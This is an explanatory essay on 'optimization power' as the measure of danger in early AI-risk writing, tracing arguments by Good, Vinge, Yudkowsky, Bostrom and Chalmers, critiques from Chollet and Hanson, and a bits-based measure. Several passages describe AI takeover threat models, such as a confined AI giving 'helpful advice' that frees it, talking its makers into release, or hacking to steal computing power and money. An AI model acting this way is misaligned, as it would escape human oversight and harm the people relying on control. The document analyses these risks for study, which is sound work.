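# Optimization power as the measure of danger in early writing on AI risk

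## Writing on AI risk before deep learning, and the machines it had in mind

Optimization power, a term from early writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by that system's standard. Between about 2001 and 2014, a small group of writers, chief among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, argued that a machine with enough of this power would probably cause a catastrophe unless its builders had got its goals right. In their argument, optimization power was what can be called the danger variable, the property whose size determines whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Science fiction usually attributed the danger to malice instead. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed the "robot rebellion" as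 a plot device. The machines they feared would be indifferent to people and would have other uses for the resources that people live on.

### The authors and their texts

This line of writing starts with the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

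Nearly three decades later, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, people coupled closely to computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

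Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what task people should set a very powerful AI, and remarked in passing that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". He described the danger more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. The same year, in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers counteracted them. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson also argued at length in 2008 over how suddenly a single AI might pull ahead of everyone else, and MIRI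 later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Academic philosophers took up the subject late. David Chalmers (2010), best known for his work on consciousness, noted in *The Singularity* that Good's paper had gone largely unappreciated and that later discussion had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular media and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises and later replied to 26 commentaries on the result. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at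 Oxford, published a paper in 2012 on how a machine's intelligence relates to its goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a far larger audience and added an equation for the growth of machine intelligence.

### Good's argument

Good argued in a few lines that a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity also beats every human at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. People designed the first such machine, so a machine that designs better than people can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

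Chalmers distinguished three stages explicitly: AI, a system at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, one more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises. The first is that there will be AI, because the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without the foresight that engineers have. The second is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, because almost any method that yields AI will allow improvement. (Brain emulation is a harder case, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent.) Good had argued for the same step in terms of cost. He thought that if a machine with ordinary human attainments were possible, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for double the price.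 The third premise is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, because each system can design a more intelligent successor. Chalmers qualified all three premises with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of inclination to build such systems, or active prevention.

The argument depends mostly on an assumption in its last premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that it might fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would still improve on the last, but intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had an upper limit not far above the human level, or if more intelligent systems were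 no better at designing other systems.

Another worry is that "intelligence" may not name any single measurable thing. Chalmers answered that the argument does not require it to. The argument needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at programming, since better programmers can write programs that program better still. It also needs a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. His examples included doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. Whether any of these does rise with programming skill is, as he said, a substantive question, and much of the later dispute about danger depends on the answer.

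This reasoning doesn't cover what the machine would do with its abilities. Good addressed that in a proviso, writing that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world. But he conceded that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant.

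Vinge thought Good had captured the essentials of runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe that confining it would work. He compared it to a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

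### Agents, preferences and utility

Docility is a vague idea, and writers in the 2000s replaced it with terms from economics and decision theory. An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an agent, but only within chess. A *preference ordering* is a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better by the agent's own standard. A chess player, for example, ranks a loss lowest, then a draw, then a win.

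A *utility function* assigns numbers to the ranking, say 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A risky move that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, so it beats a certain draw at 0.5. If the draw were worth 0.7, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but the certain draw would be the better choice. A ranking alone is therefore not enough when results are uncertain. Good already knew the rule that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. He added that a sensible reasoner also allows for the time and effort that thinking takes, a qualification later writers often left out of their simpler statements of the rule.

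*Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI improves its own design in ways that make it better at further improvements. For example, a program might rewrite its search routine to run twice as fast, then use the time it saves to look for the next rewrite. An *optimization process*, the broadest of these terms, is anything that reliably produces outcomes high in some preference ordering, whether or not it has a mind. Natural selection is the standard example.

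### The seed AI

Yudkowsky and his colleagues mostly had in mind a program that combines these parts. It has an explicit goal, in effect a utility function that its programmers wrote or at least chose. It uses a model of the world to predict the results of many possible plans, searches for a plan whose predicted results score well, acts on it, and corrects the model if the plan fails. Its own source code is part of the world it can change. Yudkowsky called such a program a *seed AI* in its early state, before it had improved itself very far.

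The design appealed to people worried about safety because they could hope to read the goal off the code. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might well reveal that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. They hoped for something similar with a self-modifying AI. Computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, so a designer might obtain strong guarantees about what the program was trying to do and how it would rewrite itself, without any guarantee that a particular tactic would succeed. The standard for rewriting was severe because a self-modifying AI might make a million changes to its code one after another, and none of them could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong, whereas a failed tactic leaves room for another try.

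In 2004 Yudkowsky described the technical task as keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant" in a self-modifying goal system, meaning something that stays fixed while the program changes everything around it. He considered this fairly straightforward in theory, and thought the hard part was choosing an invariant that would not lead to human extinction. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might end up with a utility function fully satisfied by a solar system tiled with tiny smiling faces.

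The nearest thing to a working example was the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that, under certain assumptions, makes provably optimal improvements to itself. Chalmers observed that nobody had implemented it and that the practical obstacles were large.

Deep learning, which came to dominate AI research from about 2012, produces a different kind of system. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that convert an input into an output. Engineers start with weights that do nothing useful, give the network many examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the weights a little each time so that the outputs improve by some measure. The engineers write the measure and the procedure but not the resulting behaviour, and no line in the finished network states a goal that a reader could check. If the network has anything like aims, researchers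 have to infer them from its behaviour or from laborious study of the weights. A network also does not ordinarily redesign itself as it runs.

The early writers knew about neural networks. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his account of how symbol-manipulating methods had given way by around the 1990s to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which were less brittle and learned better from experience. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2012) scornfully compared the wishful thinking of early enthusiasts to alchemy, and repeated an old, possibly apocryphal story about a network that failed at classifying photographs of tanks. He could find no first-hand report of it, but held that such failures were a serious practical concern for anyone building neural networks.

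The seed AI was therefore never the only machine in the literature. Good, the earliest of these writers, described the machine closest to what came later. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural net that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does, with small random changes in the strength of its artificial synapses. Its designers would not need a complete theory of meaning, because the net could pick up meaning from experience. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing an AI from scratch and thought machine learning or artificial evolution more likely to work. Even Yudkowsky left room for opaque designs, though as a danger. His 2004 list of easy ways to wipe out humanity began with trying things until a few of them worked, "not necessarily understanding why they work", and tacking them together. That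 description is closer to a trained network than a seed AI with a legible goal is.

How much this matters depends on whether the explicit goal was an assumption about how engineers would build AI or a prediction about what any advanced AI would become. Omohundro meant it as a prediction. He argued that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, whatever they had looked like at the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues likewise wrote that many AIs would converge on maximizing some goal. If that is right, a seed AI and a trained network start out different, but the difference may disappear as they advance. Otherwise, conclusions about the seed AI apply to networks only where separate evidence supports them.

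### Why they argued from abstract properties

None of these writers could examine a machine of the kind they described. The AI of the time played board games very well and did useful narrow work in hearing aids, route-finders and face recognition, but no system was nearly as general as a human mind. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that "we don't know how to build an AI with human-level intelligence". Chalmers, writing in the same year, thought that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that no one had come close. Vinge said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, and that the best of them was the rise of humankind.

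Early writers on AI risk reasoned from properties that a future machine would have almost by definition. Whatever it was made of, it would be good at getting results, so they could ask what would follow if it were very good at that. I. J. Good defended speculating on the ground that the share of speculation has to be highest in the early stages of any endeavour. David Chalmers defended the method more carefully, saying that numbered premises let opponents see exactly what they would have to deny and what denying it would commit them to. His own list of ways to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion, which includes diminishing returns, is a fair example of what the method can do without experiments.

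In a comment printed with Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that Yudkowsky described an AI built from a developing neural network, then asked his readers to "flash forward" to the day when it was superhumanly intelligent, with no clue to the engineering that got it there. Allen argued that an AI that reasons explicitly from the top down might bring different risks from one whose behaviour emerges from the bottom up, and that the two would probably fail in different ways. His objection exposed a weak point in Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's argument. The danger they described requires more than Good's chain of designers, which requires only that skill at design keeps rising, whatever the designers are made of. It requires a machine that pursues its goal consistently across a very wide range of situations, and in 2012 no one could say whether the machines that engineers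 would actually build would do that.

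## Why the danger was placed in optimization rather than in intelligence

Allen wanted to know how engineers would get from a neural network to the dangerous machine. Yudkowsky had chosen his vocabulary so that he could state the danger without answering that question, and the word "intelligence" made that harder.

### The change of word

In 2004 Yudkowsky preferred the term "Really Powerful Optimization Process" to "artificial intelligence". (His full phrase began with "Friendly", capitalized to mean that the AI's makers had deliberately given it motives that are good for people.) He gave his reasons for this preference only in pieces he wrote over the next four years.

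In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2002 he still contrasted natural selection, which is blind, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky's thinking changed when he tried to write a science-fiction story involving a physical effect, neither a mind nor an evolving population, that narrowly limited which futures could happen. This third example let him generalise to the notion of a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

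He preferred this to the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. People who hear that a machine has a goal tend to imagine that it wants something, and wonder whether it will think better of the goal or realise that its programmers meant something else. Nobody asks such things about the device in the story. By his own account, he saw only at this point, after missing it for six years, that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, roughly by converting everything it could reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run. He admitted that he was no longer sure of the order of events, so the memoir is weak evidence about dates, but it is better evidence that he wanted the term to stop people, himself included, from guessing at a machine's motives from their own.

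The habit of picturing a powerful mind as a person is hard to break. In a draft of his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly professed that God can be in several places and attend to several things at once. But when they retold stories in which, for example, God saves someone from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group got the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also pictured it as something like a person, though less strongly. The result supports Yudkowsky's account of the habit, but it doesn't show whether a new word would change how people think.

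Yudkowsky used natural selection to argue that design does not require a thinking designer. He described a map in which all human minds fill a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger circle for all living things, inside the huge space of possible minds. The whole map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, and natural selection belongs in that larger space, outside the space of minds. It builds complex working machinery without any thought, and biologists before the 1960s wrongly expected it to produce the kindly results they would have aimed for themselves. If a process with no mind can do that much, then whether an AI "really" thinks is a poor guide to what it can do.

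The term still needs a test, or anything that happens could count as optimization. Yudkowsky's test was whether an outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will reach the airport even though you can't predict a single turn. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Optimization* that a person playing chess against Deep Blue will similarly find it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. On a billiards table, by contrast, nobody can normally say where the balls will stop without working out each collision, so a description in terms of aims adds nothing.

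*Optimization* also separates power from intelligence. Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system's power by how unlikely its results would be by chance (the next section explains the calculation), and its intelligence by dividing that power by the resources it used. "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization," he wrote. By this measure evolution is powerful but stupid, because it produced butterflies, which engineers can't yet do, but needed an ecosystem of millions of species and an enormous stretch of time. A wasteful program running on a warehouse of computers could be as dangerous as an elegant one running on a laptop if both got the same results. Intelligence would matter to danger only because it reduces the resources needed to reach a given level of power.

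Bostrom returned to the older word "intelligence" in 2014, and the essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* complains that he used three different conceptions of it in one book. One is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform, and another is a quantity measurable along a single dimension. A machine could have that ability even if no such quantity exists, so an argument that switches between the two conceptions can go wrong unnoticed. Yudkowsky's term "optimization power" avoids this particular confusion.

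### What "necessary and sufficient" means

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient to a discussion" of an AI that could affect all of humanity, for good or ill. Taken literally, this is a claim about which concept people need to discuss such an AI. He then supported it with two remarks about machines, which turn it into a claim about danger.

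The argument that optimization power is sufficient for danger uses the example of a sceptic who insists that an AI is merely mechanical and so not really intelligent. The AI then breaks into the Internet, builds molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and wipes out humanity. The sceptic may have been right not to call the AI intelligent, but it was still able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that optimization power is also necessary, because an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers can't do humanity much good or much harm.

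Both remarks are about what an AI could do, which doesn't imply that a powerful AI will do harm. Yudkowsky had already named this mistaken inference the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In the fallacious argument, the size of the cheesecake one can make depends on one's intelligence, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument lacks a reason why the superintelligence would want to make them. Yudkowsky's other examples include an argument from his own side, that a sufficiently powerful AI could overwhelm all human resistance and wipe out humanity, and that therefore nobody should build one. He thought this argument was unsound as it stood because it depends on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to wipe out humanity.

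*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, separates claims about a superintelligence's power from claims about its goals. One premise is that a superintelligence would be able to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is a separate premise, as is the claim that very different goals lead to similar means. A reader can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible default.

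Yudkowsky thought the division between capability and motive was useful but slightly anthropomorphic. A person can be brilliant and idle, but an optimization process counts as powerful only to the extent that it moves the world towards some target. Once such a process is running, the world will end up somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the remaining question is where. This is why he treated "powerful" as alarming before saying anything about goals, and described the task as choosing one particular process with a good target.

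A drawback of defining power by results is that the claim that such power is enough to make a process dangerous becomes close to true by definition, since a process that can steer the whole world against opposition can also harm the people in it. The further claim that a machine very good at thinking would have this kind of power could turn out to be false. Yudkowsky and Bostrom defended it mostly by pointing to human beings as an example.

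### Guns, money and the village idiot

Yudkowsky often heard the objection that "intelligence is no match for a gun", and was often asked where an AI would get money. He thought that both responses came from picturing intelligence as what separates a professor from other people. Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how strongly people's scores on different mental tests go together, measures roughly that. But *g* describes differences within one species, and Yudkowsky was concerned with the ability that nearly all people share and mice lack. He granted that a professor with an IQ of 160 may starve while a chief executive with an IQ of 120 becomes a billionaire, because enthusiasm, social skill and education also count. But social skills reside in the brain too, and Yudkowsky noted that chimpanzees lack the mental abilities a chief executive needs.

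On this view guns and money are products of intelligence, so it makes little sense to treat them as its rivals. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* begins five million years ago, when the ancestors of lions and wolves had teeth and claws, their prey had armour and venom, and no species had won or seemed likely to. The ancestors of human beings had soft fingers that could not break a tree. An observer would have thought it absurd that such creatures might one day melt metal, which takes far more heat than their bodies could produce, or alter DNA, which is far too small for fingers to manipulate. Humans did both by indirect means. Money is an even clearer example, because it exists only for the species that invented it. The essay applies the same argument to AI, against the view that an AI connected to the Internet could do nothing of interest until a programmer built it a robot body.

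Yudkowsky also held that the whole range of human intelligence, from the village idiot to Einstein, fits into a small dot on the line from amoeba to human. He thought people instead imagine that range as a long line and place a future AI somewhere near Einstein. Bostrom adopted the comparison. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he suggested that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence, and he thought of humans as the dumbest animals capable of building a global community.

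The small dot rests on a genetic argument. Suppose that a mental ability requires ten genes and that half the population carries each of them, independently. Only one person in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, has the full set. That is too rare for selection to favour the parts, so complicated machinery has to be nearly universal in a species before it can evolve at all. Einstein therefore had the same mental parts as everybody else, perhaps slightly better tuned. This is a good argument about parts, but it doesn't establish that small differences in tuning have small effects. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, holds that the range of human abilities is surprisingly wide. The line also has no units, so "small dot" is a claim about how alike human brains are and doesn't measure what they achieve.

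Bostrom tried to be more specific about how thinking turns into power. Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* lists six strategically important tasks: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic production. A system far enough above the human level at one of these has what he called a cognitive superpower. With social manipulation, for instance, a confined AI could talk its makers into letting it out, and with hacking it could steal computing power and money. The list is a fairly direct answer to the questions about guns and money, since an AI good enough at research or business can obtain both.

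Bostrom argued that the machine doesn't need to have all six from the start. In a passage quoted in a blog's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), he says that if a system can increase its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are "within a system's indirect reach", because it can develop any skill it lacks. A system with the full set might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which a later section discusses. The argument depends heavily on one of the six tasks, increasing one's own intelligence. It also assumes that a system that can't do one of the other five is held back by its thinking, but an AI might be unable to manufacture drugs because it has no laboratory.

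### Culture and circumstance

The argument that intelligence brings power over other species rests on one case, human dominance. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees compelling but asks for a larger sample. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, for example, and one could ask whether they dominate leopards in anything like the way people dominate chimpanzees. If greater intelligence generally gave power over other species, there should be many such cases, and human dominance should look less unusual than it does.

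Robin Hanson attributes the peculiarity to culture. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted a passage in which Hanson says that human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and that the difference at first allowed faster innovation but did not directly improve performance. In his account, humans won mainly because they shared culture, which plausibly has a threshold. Skills build up only if each generation forgets less than it learns. Even a slight margin lets them accumulate for thousands of years, so a small difference in brains ends up as a huge difference in power. Hanson offered this as one of fifteen points in one paragraph. When a reader objected that the works cited there did not support such strong assertions, Muehlhauser agreed, and the point about culture has no citation. It is still a serious alternative to Yudkowsky's explanation.

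Vinding argued that the step from no cumulative technology to cumulative technology is a step from zero to one and can't happen a second time, so a machine might exceed us in brainpower as much as we exceed chimpanzees without a comparable jump in what it could do. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. For example, a person with a telephone and a library can do far more than the same person without them.

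The fullest version of this objection came from François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" he argued that intelligence always depends on its situation. A human brain works because it has a human body, an upbringing and a civilization around it. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language later, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words and nothing to read. If brainpower alone determined how much control people have over their surroundings, those with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control, and mostly they don't. Chollet concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve about as much as a smart person does.

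Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly asked why each of Chollet's arguments doesn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on a body and an environment, and none has ever built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans would not reach the Moon. This reply works well against the claim that an intelligence can't rise far above its circumstances, but less well against Hanson and Vinding, who can explain what made humans more capable than chimpanzees and argue that humans have already got all they can from it.

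He also took on Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with a coin. A simple rule due to Laplace is that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

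After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. It starts with no assumption about which way the coin is biased, but its estimates adjust to any bias within a few hundred tosses and lose little accuracy if the coin is fair. It is therefore more general than a rule that always gives heads 73%. A person is more general still, and will notice a strict alternation of heads and tails that Laplace's rule would treat as a fair coin. The theorem averages over worlds with no regularities, but our world has them. I think this fully answers the theorem, though it leaves open how far the ordering by generality extends above the human level.

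Yudkowsky's best evidence came from the board game Go. Human mastery of Go is about as cultural as a skill can be, since players learn from records of past games and masters teach children. AlphaGo started from such records. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. John von Neumann, the usual example of a supremely gifted mathematician, could not have done that. So what the best humans can manage alone does not limit what a machine can manage alone. He also cited Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of players who coordinated online under the lead of four chess masters, where adding more brains helped surprisingly little.

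Go and chess are easy cases, however. A program that plays Go has the exact rules, so it can easily try out millions of games and know for certain who won each. Nobody has exact rules for a drug trial or a war. Yudkowsky answered that needing some experience doesn't imply needing a lot of it, or decades of it. That is correct, but it doesn't imply that a little will be enough. He said at the outset that he was testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

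Another limit might be the complexity of the environment. The survey *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that this complexity restricts how well anything can be predicted, and so how much intelligence can achieve. A better planner has little advantage over an ordinary one when the result depends on details that no one can observe. This would weaken long-range strategy the most of Bostrom's superpowers, and would affect hacking less because breaking into a computer doesn't require predicting events years ahead.

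A machine could acquire human culture more easily than a feral child could. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and he pointed out that people have to teach each newborn from the beginning, whereas a program can copy what another program knows. If accumulated knowledge is the source of human power, an AI can start with most of it. Hanson replied, in the discussion thread *How is this not a surface analogy?*, that early humans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, because species don't exchange genes, but that people imitate one another, which has limited the gains of whoever innovates first. Yudkowsky answered that improvements might spread from one AI to another and still not reach people, who can't install a better cortical algorithm. He also conceded that the rise of humankind was an analogy, which he used mainly to keep people from dismissing a large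 change as absurd.

The sufficiency claim holds only conditionally. If a machine can get results in the world at large against people trying to stop it, its power is enough for a catastrophe, whatever anyone calls that power. The comparison with chimpanzees is a reason to take such a machine seriously, but it can't establish how much better the machine's thinking would have to be, or how much equipment and cooperation it would also need.

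### Harm without a powerful optimizer

The claim that optimization power is necessary for danger is easier to dispute than the claim that it is sufficient. A simple program that launches missiles whenever a radar reading passes a threshold cannot plan or solve problems, but a faulty reading could make it start a nuclear war. People gave the program its destructive capacity when they connected it to the missiles. In his remark about weak AIs, Yudkowsky assumes that an AI does harm by steering towards what it prefers, but this program would do harm by accident.

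An AI can also be dangerous through misuse. A narrow system that helps a chemist find toxic compounds need not be able to steer anything beyond its own search, because the chemist supplies the aim and carries out the rest of the plan. Many narrow systems working in parallel might also speed up dangerous research without any one of them matching a human scientist. Yudkowsky could answer that the people and their tools together still form a powerful optimization process, but then examining the AI alone would not reveal the danger.

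Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower catastrophe in which no AI seizes power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people have less leverage to make them respond. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Humanity might permanently lose its influence through a series of steps that each seemed sensible to whoever took them.

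This argument is about incentives, and it may underrate how far voters and governments could resist. The systems it describes have to be good enough to replace people in most kinds of work. But a system can do an accountant's job very well without being able to steer the world, and on this account it doesn't need that ability. The size of the catastrophe therefore need not depend on how powerful each AI is.

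Yudkowsky's vocabulary can cover this case. In the comments on *Optimization*, a reader objected that what a person can build depends on the surrounding society, since someone who could build a motor vehicle from a junkyard with a workshop and the Internet might manage only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of his reasons for writing "optimization process" rather than just "optimizer". He said that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. An economy full of AI systems could therefore count as a powerful optimization process, and its drift away from human interests as a failure of its target. On that reading, the necessity claim still holds, but the measure of danger is a property of the whole economy, and engineers who tested its AI systems one at a time could find each of them weak and obedient.

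## Measuring optimization power in bits

Calling a program or a whole economy a powerful optimization process means little unless there is some way to compare its power with that of other processes. Yudkowsky sketched a measure in *Optimization* and worked it out the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The unit is the bit, which in information theory is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. (Bostrom later used the words "optimization power" for something else, the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent.)

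### How the calculation works

Start with an outcome space, which is a list of everything that could have happened. Choose a measure on it, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a weight. If the list is finite, one can simply count the outcomes, which gives them all the same weight. Then take the preference ordering of the process and find every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. Add up the weights of those outcomes and divide by the weight of the whole space. If the resulting share is *p*, the optimization power is

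−log<sub>2</sub>(*p*).

Each time the target halves, the score rises by one bit. If only one outcome in a million is as good as the one achieved, the score is about 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the share of outcomes that are good enough soon becomes very small. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

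Suppose someone wants as many as possible of eight switches to be on, and gets seven on. There are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible settings. Eight of them have exactly seven switches on and one has all eight on, so 9 settings in 256 do at least as well, and the score is 4.83 bits. All eight on would score the maximum of 8 bits. Four on, the most common result of random flipping, scores 0.65 bits because 163 settings do at least as well. Chance usually produces a score slightly above zero, so such a score is not evidence that anyone set the switches deliberately.

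The calculation counts all outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The rarity of the exact outcome would be useless as a measure of optimization, because any random setting of eight on/off switches is also one in 256.

Scores for independent tasks add up. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Bostrom's institute, gave the example of a system that hits a quarter of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits). It has hit one thirty-second of the combined possibilities, which is 5 bits. This works only if the system has to do well at each task separately. If the eight switches are divided into two groups of four, with all four on in the first group and three on in the second, the groups score 4 and 1.68 bits, a total of 5.68. The same seven switches scored only 4.83 bits when all that mattered was the number of switches on, because the target was larger: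 the switch that was off could be in either group.

Yudkowsky also connected the measure with entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Setting a switch whose position was unknown removes one bit of disorder from the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, at least as much disorder must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, which doesn't matter to anyone because nobody has preferences about the photon. If an agent cared equally about every detail of the universe, it could never improve anything by its own standard, since each gain would bring an equal loss elsewhere.

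### Dependence on the baseline

Counting settings amounts to assuming that each switch is on half the time by default. Yudkowsky meant the measure to use the probabilities of outcomes without optimization, which may be quite different from those that counting gives. If each switch is on by default with probability 0.9, the chance of getting at least seven on is 81%, and having seven on scores 0.30 bits instead of 4.83.

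| Chance that each switch is on by default | Chance of seven or more on | Score for seven on | Score for all eight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000073 | 20.4 bits | 26.6 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 4.83 bits | 8.00 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.30 bits | 1.22 bits |

A figure in bits therefore has no meaning until someone states the baseline, which is easy for switches and hard for an AI acting in the world. Armstrong observed that the baseline has to describe worlds without the AI, while the achieved outcome is a world that contains it. The outcome can't exactly match any baseline world, so the calculation has to ignore some differences, and no one has a general rule for choosing which ones.

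Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, made a similar point about Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport. The drive looks impressive compared with turning at random at every junction, but you never expected your friend to do that. To get the random baseline, you have to ignore your friend's goal while keeping the roads and the car the same, so you must already know which part of the scene is the agent. Demski thinks the measure is useful for checking a suspicion that something is an optimizer, but not for finding optimizers on its own.

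Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) raised the same worry. One argued that choosing the baseline is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and anyone who can state the default probability of a taco in each place has already worked out most of what they wanted to learn from the measure. Another objected that no outcome would surprise someone who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer. Alex Altair, who has written several drafts on the theory of optimization, replied that the relevant surprise is what you would feel if you believed no optimizer was present, which you can calculate even if you know there is one. This answers the second objection, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two baselines that both leave the optimizer out.

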